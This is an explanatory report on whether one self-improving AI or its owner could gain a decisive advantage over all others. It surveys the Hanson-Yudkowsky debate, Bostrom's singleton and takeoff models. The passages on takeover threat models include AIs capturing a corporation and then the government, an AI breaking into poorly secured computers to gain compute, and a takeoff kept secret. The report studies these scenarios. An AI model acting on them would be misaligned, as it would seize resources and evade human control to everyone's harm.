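# Could one self-improving AI gain a decisive advantage over all others?

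## What would it mean for one AI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design better AI systems and each generation takes less time to arrive than the last. Some researchers think this would leave one system, or the company or government behind it, far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Others think the gains would spread, as they did with most earlier technologies. The outcome affects how dangerous advanced AI might be, because a world with several roughly equal powers has ways to restrain a bad one that a world with a single power lacks.

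The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that the first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

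This argument compares machines only with people. If two laboratories reach ultraintelligence a month apart, every step still holds, which leaves open whether the one-month lead matters.

Writers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems that then do the next round of improving. The "self" is loose, since a model that writes the training code for its successor takes part in the loop even if it never modifies itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) identifies three places where the loop could run: in software, where AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI; in chip technology; and in chip production, where robots build and run the factories. Each has its own delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of newly designed chips takes many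 months, and building a chip factory takes years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Davidson and colleagues now regard a fast takeoff as very unlikely because training takes time and the supply of chips is limited. Even with very aggressive assumptions, a model of takeoff speeds gives a takeoff of months.

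### Speed, spread and control

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three questions: how fast AI improves, whether the gains stay in one place, and whether whoever is ahead can turn the lead into control over everyone else. A local takeoff is one in which a single project far outpaces the rest of the world. It is called "foom" in the late-2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, which Dai and Crowley outline in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

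A takeoff can be fast without being local. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes one such case. American companies build superintelligent AI first and have abundant brainwork to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. So the AI systems tell workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines already in German factories, and those robots build more robots there. If several American companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the profit. Growth could then be faster than anything on record without anyone controlling it. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that all the copies of an AI program could together outdo the rest of humanity without forming one strategic unit, because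 different owners may direct different copies.

Even a slow takeoff could leave one power far ahead of the others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, one of them ahead in AI. The leading bloc uses its AI more widely, learns from that use, improves its systems, earns more, and spends the earnings on chips and data centres that the other bloc cannot match. This process does not require recursive self-improvement. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. In some, the early lead faded as technology spread or as investment adjusted slowly. In others, even modest leads grew into extreme ones. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can rely on it, so the results are better evidence that one bloc could gradually become dominant than of how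 likely this is.

One way to measure a leader's advantage is by its time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) gives this example in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay that assumes AI would repeat the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a country thirty years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world; the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the higher speed, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage, and technology projects do sometimes hold leads of that length. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability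 to take over at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong tailwind then pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal. The tailwind represents discoveries that everybody can use. A company that draws nine-tenths of its new ideas from public research is in the same position, so a three-year lead at the start of takeoff will shrink. Kokotajlo still held that a short lead would be enough in a fast-moving world, but he gave up the assumption that a leader could easily keep one.

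An AI can have a lead of any length without having control. Bostrom calls a lead sufficient for control a decisive strategic advantage, which Sytsma quotes him as defining by technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A party can have this ability and never use it. If it does use it, the result may be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It need not be a tyranny, or even a government in the usual sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour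 one another. Countries might even form a singleton by agreement, without any of them first gaining a lead.

### Who would hold the advantage

The "it" in Bostrom's definition could be an AI acting for itself, a company, a state or a coalition of states. Which is most likely depends partly on what the feedback loop includes. If better software alone drives the explosion, the owners of existing chips and algorithms control it, and Davidson and colleagues think power could end up in one country or even one company, most probably American. If chips must improve as well, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain leverage through their semiconductor industries. An explosion that also needs new factories, mines and power stations would give China and the Gulf states leverage too, and spread power most widely.

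Forethought considers a scenario in which a country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage by outgrowing every other economy, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. The country would need to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already produce between them. It would also need to stop others from copying its technology, which might be extremely hard. A single company is less likely than a country to gain such an advantage, though Forethought calls even that "strikingly plausible" in the same essay.

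Companies and states are not always separate cases. When critics objected that no corporation could win a war against the US government, Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he was instead imagining a corporation that takes over the government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, all made more effective by AI. Usually he also imagined that AI systems had already taken over the corporation, in which case they would hold the advantage, not the company. In a milder version of the same distinction, Grace says that the people who build an AI, those who control the project and those on whose behalf the finished system acts may be three different groups.

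This matters for catastrophic risk because the holder's aims would decide what happens to everybody else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares this to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If the holder were an AI with goals its makers never intended, humans would be in the gorillas' position. If the holder were a small group of people, the danger would be closer to a coup, on a larger scale than any before. A group with better intentions might do little with the same advantage. Kokotajlo suggests such a group could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

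If a singleton were bad, nobody outside it could correct it. When an ordinary state ruins its economy, Bostrom points out, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, better ideas arrive from abroad, and neighbours may intervene. A singleton has no neighbours, and surveillance and other security technology might let it last indefinitely. Bostrom did not conclude that many competing powers are safer, because they can fall into arms races that end in enormous destruction, which a good singleton would stop. Some AI catastrophes would not require a decisive advantage, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself without ever dominating anything.

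### The argument as a chain of four claims

The usual case for expecting one dominant AI rests on four claims:

1. Research feeds back on itself: AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate.
2. Rivals cannot keep up with the project that is ahead.
3. The lead becomes large enough to dominate the world.
4. The leader chooses to use it.

Feedback loops are common. In the discussion under her post, Grace asks why investing money to get more money should give steady growth while intelligence gives an explosion. Part of the answer is how strong the loop is. Davidson and colleagues expect acceleration only where doubling the research input more than doubles the output. With a weaker loop, handing research to AI brings a burst of progress that may then slow down. A weak loop would not rule out dominance, though, because Sytsma's leading bloc can pull away through deployment and investment.

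People disagree more sharply about whether rivals can keep up. Bostrom argued, in Grace's summary, that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, dissented in the same post by comparing AI with ordinary technologies. He argued that inventors usually sell or lease what they make, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it, and that even in wartime it tends to spread across a coalition. A small group with better tools also does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its tools are good enough to make up for its size. In his view, anyone who predicts a lone winner therefore has to explain why AI would be different. Christiano accepted that a large, abrupt jump in productivity would be a sufficient explanation,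 but he thought such a jump unlikely.

Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead, but the advantage a lead gives can depend on who holds it. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have taken over the world by attacking Soviet cities. One noted that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it hard.

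The United States did not try. Kokotajlo writes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that holders of a decisive advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to use one. One reader of Grace's summary thought this was partly because of attitudes to risk, since a government would probably refuse an even chance of world rule or ruin, while a machine indifferent to risk might accept it. Some of these decisions would also come early, while the lead was still small. The country that Forethought describes could outgrow the world without attacking anyone, but its government would first have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, and accept the loss of income.

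## How do unequal rates of improvement turn a small lead into a large one?

Suppose that two developers are equally good at research and follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. The leader's advantage can still become enormous, even though the follower reaches every milestone three months later.

Let A(t) stand for the leader's capability at time t, and τ (the Greek letter tau) for the length of its lead. Capability here means some quantity that can double, such as the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. The follower is where the leader was τ ago, so the follower's capability is A(t − τ), and the capability ratio between them is

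A(t) / A(t − τ)

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the factor by which the leader's own capability grew during the last τ. Suppose the follower always stays three months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the ratio is 2^(1/4), or about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 2^3, or 8. If it doubles every week, the ratio is 2^13, or about 8,200. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

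A single speed-up is enough to widen the ratio between the leader's software and a follower's. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that AI software has doubled every three months in recent years. Its central assumption is that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress eight times as fast. At those rates, a three-month lead is a factor of 2 before automation. After the leader has worked at the higher speed for three months, with the follower still at the old rate, the gap is a factor of 2^8, or 256, without any further acceleration.

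### The growth equation

What happens to the ratio after that depends on whether the leader's growth speeds up or slows down. Most recent work on the question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, R is the research input at that moment, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25 and the research input stays fixed, each doubling of capability lowers the percentage growth rate by about 16%.

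In most industries R is a number of people, which grows slowly. When AI does the research, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Setting R proportional to A, and collecting the constants into k, gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is k × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as capability rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually write this comparison as a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β, and ask whether it is above or below 1. Forethought's version also allows for experiments, which need chips as well as thought. With the stock of chips fixed, extra AI researchers then add less, and r is lower. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

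More intuitively, r is the number of times the technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. With λ equal to 1, the equation makes A^β grow in proportion to that total, so doubling the total produces 1/β doublings of A. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the threshold with an example. An economy has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output, and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 units. If output has exactly doubled, to 40, reinvesting the same 10% share supplies those 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has more than doubled, growth speeds up.

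The human population grew this way for most of the last two thousand years. In Davidson and colleagues' rough figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people inventing better ways to farm.

When r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates slowly. Forethought's central guess for r is 1.2, and with its other central values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. But if nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings in the model would take only about 29 times as long as the first, so capability would become infinite in a finite time.

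### What happens to a three-month lead

When r is below 1, the capability ratio falls towards 1. A simple example is A = t², with t in years, which solves the growth equation when the exponent on A is ½ (for instance, when λ = ½ and β = 1, so that r = ½). The ratio is then (t/(t − τ))², and a fixed τ affects it less as t grows. The absolute difference between the two developers still increases, from 0.44 after one year to 4.9 after ten, but the leader's capability rises from 1 to 100 over the same period.

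When r equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes.

When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. The standard example is A = 1/(T − t), where T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. If the follower is τ years behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + τ/(T − t), which increases without limit as t approaches T. At T, the follower's capability is only 1/τ, or 4 for a three-month lead. This example is extreme because the exponent on A in its growth equation is 2, a value approached only when λ is 1 and β is close to zero.

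For a three-month lead, with T set at two years, the ratios are:

| Time since the start | r below 1 (A = t²) | r = 1 (doubling yearly) | r above 1 (A = 1/(2 − t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.78 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 1 year 9 months | 1.36 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 1 year 11 months | 1.32 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 1 week before the end of year 2 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 14 |
| 10 years | 1.05 | 1.19 | no value |

After one year, the gap is widest in the column where it is closing. The value of r determines whether the ratio rises or falls, but the ratio's size at any moment depends on how fast the leader is growing. A large gap is therefore poor evidence that r is above 1. Burtsev (2026) makes a similar point about speed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arguing that plenty of money, chips and people can produce rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop that has just become self-amplifying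 may look like ordinary progress for some time.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. One obstacle is what he calls the generation time, the time between one AI system and the improved system that replaces it. He illustrates it with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed in two years. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. This requires generations to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. If every generation must take at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each one adds.

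The ratio between two developers' capabilities can keep growing even if both capabilities remain finite at every date. Ord describes a system that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on. If both developers follow the formula for that growth, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 23 times as capable as the other after one year and about 850 times after two.

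Ord thinks the most likely path is for growth to begin as a slow exponential driven by people, speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't shrink any further, and finally level off. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the ratio between two developers three months apart would rise from 1.2 to 8, stay there during the fast phase, and then fall back towards 1 as growth levelled off.

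### When one developer really is faster

So far, this report has assumed that the follower makes the same progress as the leader, only later. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 7* that a large gap can also come from a sudden jump, or from one project growing consistently faster than the others for a time.

Suppose two developers start with equal capability, and one doubles its capability every six months while the other takes nine. After three years, the first has doubled six times and the second four, so they are at 64 and 16 times their starting level, a ratio of 4. After six years, they have doubled twelve and eight times, and the ratio is 16. The ratio doubles every eighteen months as long as both keep their pace. The time lead also grows, which it did not do when both were on the same path. After three years, the slower developer needs another eighteen months to reach the faster one's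 current position, and after six years it needs another three years.

That example assumes steady exponential growth, but the effect of a lasting research advantage depends on r. Suppose one developer gets twice as much progress as its rival from the same effort, so its k is twice as large. If r is ½ and the rival follows A = t², the faster developer follows A = (2t)² and stays four times as capable. If r is 1, the ratio between them grows exponentially. If r is above 1, a much smaller advantage is enough to produce a large lead. Suppose growth follows dA/dt = kA², both developers start at A = 1, and k is 1.1 for one and 1 for the other. The faster developer is only 11% ahead halfway to the date at which its rival's formula reaches infinity, but it is ten times as capable nine-tenths of the way there.

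### How copying closes the gap

None of these calculations includes what the follower can learn from the leader. In practice, ideas spread through publications, staff who change jobs, copied products and theft, and repeating a discovery is usually easier than making it first.

The simplest way to include this spillover is to measure the gap in doublings and assume that copying closes a fixed share of it each year, say half. A follower who starts eight times behind (three doublings) and otherwise grows as fast as the leader is then 2.8 times behind after one year, 1.7 times after two and 1.3 times after three. If the leader grows faster, copying keeps the gap from growing past a fixed size. For the developers who double every six and nine months, the ratio without copying would be 4 after three years and 16 after six. With copying, it is about 1.8 and 1.9, and it never passes 2.

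Copying takes time, however, and a faster takeoff leaves less of it. If the rate of copying stays the same but the leader doubles every month and the follower every two months, the leader gains six doublings a year on the follower, and copying holds the ratio only at about 400. Even a follower who steals everything the leader has, six months late, is behind by a factor of 64 if the leader's capability doubles monthly. How fast AI advances actually spread between developers is an empirical question, covered later.

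Spillover can also make the whole field accelerate when no developer could accelerate alone. Burtsev gives each laboratory a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how much further improvement a small improvement leads to, after allowing for research getting harder. Above 1, improvements build on themselves. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a number of 0.7 from their own work and pass a further 0.4 to each other. An improvement that both have then has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so it grows and the two accelerate together. An improvement that puts one ahead has a number of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the lead fades.

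In one of Burtsev's simulations, three closed laboratories with short development cycles exchange little, and the gap between them widens as the strongest one's advantage accumulates. In another, three laboratories that are each below 1 share freely. The sharing group goes from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while the closed group takes 6.1 years despite putting in more research effort (the sharing group puts in 20% less). Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show that secrecy can preserve a lead while slowing the field as a whole.

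### How ceilings close the gap

A ceiling on capability closes the gap even if nobody copies anything, because the leader reaches it first and can't improve further while the follower catches up. Suppose capability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, doubling every month while it is far below the ceiling and slowing as it gets close, and the follower is always three months behind. Early on, the leader is 8 times as capable as the follower. When the leader is halfway to the ceiling, the follower is at one-ninth of it, and the ratio is 4.5. The ratio falls to 1.8 three months later and to 1.1 three months after that, even though the follower is still three months behind.

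Software progress can stop accelerating long before it reaches its limit. Forethought's model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. Growth slows from then on, and the ratio begins to shrink soon afterwards.

Progress may stop at different levels for different developers. Ord lists several possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. If two developers both end up with the best possible software but one has ten times as many chips, a gap remains. A shortage of chips or electricity also limits progress, but construction eases that limit over time. Such a shortage can let a follower with spare capacity catch up while the leader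 waits for a power station.

If both developers face the same ceiling, the gap between them eventually closes. In the logistic example, though, the leader has an eightfold advantage while both are far from the ceiling, and it may be able to use that advantage before the gap closes.

### Crossover

A leader keeps its lead more easily if its progress comes from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) quotes Bostrom's definition of "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's improvement "is mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. The company in Kokotajlo's example is well short of crossover because it draws nine-tenths of its new ideas from public research.

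Grace uses Google to show how far away this point can be. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. A 10% improvement would make the staff nearly 10% more productive only if Google's products organised almost everything its employees do, including their thoughts.

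A small extension of the growth model shows why a lead widens faster after crossover. In this version, each project's growth rate is the sum of the outside world's contribution, which is 1 for every project, and its own AI's contribution, which equals the AI's capability. Before crossover, a leader with a capability of 0.2 and a follower with 0.1 grow at rates of 1.2 and 1.1, so the leader grows only 9% faster despite having twice the capability. After crossover, at capabilities of 20 and 10, they grow at rates of 21 and 11, and the leader grows almost twice as fast. As Grace observed in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, if most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

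A developer can automate all of its own research and still be short of crossover, because outside work also contributes to its progress and becomes more productive as other developers' AI improves. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace found Bostrom's case for an early crossover weak. Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract so much interest and money that one project would drive most of its own improvement. Grace replied that effort on particular projects increases all the time without any of them rivaling the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. She also looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, and saw surprisingly little trace of the increase in measures of progress. The growth equation assumes that research effort drives progress, but that link was hard to find in this case.

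### Can one number stand for capability?

The argument so far treats capability as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a weak researcher equal one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI can handle, from capability in a narrower sense, which is the share of research tasks AI can handle. Whichever of the two improves more slowly eventually determines the overall rate of progress.

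A huge lead in AI efficiency can give only a modest lead in research if people must still do some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, people do the tasks AI cannot, and those tasks limit overall progress. Given his estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of all research tasks raises total research at most about sixfold, however many copies are running. A leader whose AI is 8,200 times as efficient as its rival's, but can do only the same half of the tasks, is therefore far less than 8,200 times as good at research.

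The leader may also be ahead in only one kind of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at optimising code while most other skills lag behind. Progress could also speed up briefly and then stall. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, then overall efficiency only doubles even if that process no longer needs any computing. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, since AI will probably help more with tasks whose results are easy to check.

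A harder problem is that the size of the ratio depends on the scale. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, which have risen exponentially. Ord knows of no agreed way to decide which scale is the natural one for intelligence. Some scales can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. A rival that still fails once in a thousand tasks is then infinitely far behind on that scale, even though its success rate is only a tenth of a percentage point lower.

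The time lead avoids this problem because it is the gap between the dates on which two developers reach the same level, and those dates don't depend on the number assigned to that level.

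## Why did Yudkowsky expect one AI to pull away, and why did Hanson and Christiano disagree?

The best-known argument about local takeoff took place in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson then shared. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which aimed to build a safe self-improving AI. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. They agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that growth would then speed up greatly. Hanson guessed that the economy might double every week to month. But he expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries, while Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one AI.

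### An AI that works on its own design

By 2008, engineers had been using computers to design better computers for decades, yet no company or country had gained a lasting lead by doing so. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributed this to supply chains. A firm that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, and it can't improve either. Its gains compound only through work it does itself. The more of its own inputs a group produces, the further it can pull away, and an AI that designs AI produces intelligence, the most important input.

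In the posts that followed, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a sudden, local jump. The main one was the feedback loop of self-improvement. Natural selection produced the human brain, which then stayed roughly the same while people built up science and technology. An AI that finds a better way to store memories can install it in itself, and the improved AI then looks for the next improvement. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Fixed human brains had already produced roughly exponential progress, so he expected an AI that also improved its own mind either to do much better or to run out of improvements and stop. For example, a program that optimises other programs can optimise itself, but it gets faster only once. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would need "exactly the right law of diminishing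 returns".

The growth equation allows for outcomes between a halt and an explosion over a weekend. On Forethought's central values, if the first doubling of software took a month and nothing else changed, sixty doublings would take about 28 months, which is still very fast.

Yudkowsky's second reason was insight, meaning knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier, as calculus did for physics. If AI depends on a few such insights, a project that finds one can jump past its rivals. In 2011 he guessed that about ten of these insights were still missing. He expected the fastest growth to start when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

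He also thought a great deal of computing power was available for better software to use. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by renting computers or breaking into poorly secured ones across the internet. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the work will take five years, and every later improvement will also run on all the new hardware. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed mind could turn much of that difference into faster thought.

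The case for a local takeoff also needed barriers to sharing, since the gains would spread if rivals could copy them. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, neither can simply read the other's, even if they run the same source code. AI projects in 2008 had so little in common that programmers usually trained each new system from scratch. An improvement to one system's internal workings would therefore tend to stay in that system.

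### What a one-day lead could be worth

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an imagined race between several countries to copy scanned human brains into software (Hanson calls such copies "ems", short for emulations). One country succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers still have problems, but they are sane and clever enough to start fixing them. The other countries' emulations have seizures and memory faults and can't do research yet.

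The computers in this story are so advanced that the first researchers think 10,000 times as fast as a person. In the first hour, they get a little over a year of working time and use it to reach 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour, they get eleven years and reach a million times human speed. If they stay at that speed, the remaining 22 hours of their lead give them about 2,500 years of research before any rival can begin.

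The other countries could ask the leader to publish its methods. But the leader would have to trust that none of them was hiding a technique of its own, such as a way to run emulations ten times as fast, because an advantage of that size could grow enormously within a day.

Hanson asked whether the scenario required one team to build more computers in a day than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky said it didn't, because a cubic metre of such computers and a megawatt of electricity would be plenty, and the new software would run on hardware that already existed. He accepted that the advantage would disappear without this stock of fast computers. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would amount to about 14 minutes of human thought.

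He didn't expect this future to happen, since he thought a careless AI project would probably come first. He used the example to show that races become less stable as the system being improved does more of the research itself. A laboratory that finds a way to make batteries 50% better still has to build a factory, but if its researchers are software, they can use a 50% gain in thinking speed at once to look for the next gain.

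### Three kinds of technological landscape

Hanson worried that this way of thinking could bring about the race it described. In *Total Tech Wars*, he wrote that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any of them as a war. If one large group believes it must win completely or lose completely, it will stop sharing and start preparing, and the others may then have to do the same. Hanson therefore wanted a reason other than everybody's expectations to think AI was especially likely to produce a single winner.

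Yudkowsky replied in the comments by describing three possible situations:

- **Smooth:** nobody comes to dominate, even if the participants keep their technology to themselves.
- **Steep:** if nobody shares, one participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they do share, the leader contributes only a small part of total progress and can't dominate.
- **Cliffs:** sharing doesn't prevent dominance. The participants may share everything up to a certain date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that would let it take over. Or one may leave the agreement, go on learning from what the others publish, and keep its own advances secret.

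Expectations decide whether one project wins only when a lead brings a large but not overwhelming advantage. In that case, people who believe the winner will take everything stop sharing, which allows one project to win. Yudkowsky thought this was probably true of nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), but he thought a lead in AI would bring such a large advantage that one project would win whatever people expected.

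A technology may move from one landscape to another. Copying holds a leader back less when progress is faster, so sharing that keeps rivals close to the leader today could fail to do so during a takeoff, even if nobody became more secretive.

The landscape also determines which policies make sense. On steep ground, rival projects can reduce the danger by exchanging information or, as Hanson suggested, by buying shares in one another, so that each gains if another wins. These measures may fail at a cliff, where whoever makes the last discovery has far more to gain by breaking the agreement. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared its assumptions. But he warned that if AI can't easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so could provoke a serious and needless conflict.

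### Many small pieces

Hanson doubted a local takeoff mainly because he thought progress in minds, as in cities, comes from getting a great many details right. In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post, he used New York as an example. The land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city is organised, which nobody fully understands. Because a city's success depends on so many details, nobody worries that someone will discover a deep theory of cities, build a vastly better one in the desert, grow rich and conquer the world, though this is possible in principle. Hanson thought minds also have so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

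Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its few most important and least replaceable features) from its content (the many small pieces it accumulates). If AI improves mainly by adding content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. A series of deep architectural insights could change that, but it would have to be long. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

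Hanson expected common standards to appear as the field matured. In *Shared AI Wins*, he wrote that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few that work, after which anyone who sticks to an unusual standard is at a disadvantage. On this view, the incompatible systems of 2008 were a sign that AI was young.

A small group that works alone also gives up everyone else's discoveries. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he reposted during the debate, Hanson complained that futurists imagine groups far more self-sufficient than any real ones. They picture space colonies that need almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build one. Isolated groups do become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and the trading groups start far ahead.

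### How short would a takeoff have to be?

Hanson found the speed of takeoff the hardest part of Yudkowsky's story to believe. For one project to win alone, its takeoff would have to be shorter than both the usual lead between teams and the time others need to react. If the leader is six months ahead, a one-week takeoff would be over before the runner-up's began. But if takeoff lasts two years, the runner-up would start its own a quarter of the way through, and everyone else would have time to copy, regulate or attack the leader.

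Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to dominant, which he put at about sixty doublings. To do this in a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect all this growth in a week. Programmers might spend years bringing the AI to the critical point. It would then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it could build advanced nanotechnology, and the rest of the growth would follow. He added that a two-year takeoff would still support his main argument.

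Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and others noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that two years of secrecy would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A one-week takeoff beats rivals by speed alone, but a two-year takeoff stays within one project only if that project can hide its work or rivals can't use what they learn about it.

Hanson was also unpersuaded by the mathematical argument from feedback loops, because ordinary economies are full of them. Better transport lets people specialise, and some of them specialise in improving transport. Dozens of these loops run at once, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson compared Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either halt or explode to a business plan in which a product either finds almost no demand or earns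 billions. Showing that half of all imaginable models lead to billions doesn't make that outcome likely, since very few real investments earn that much.

### Did earlier leaps spread?

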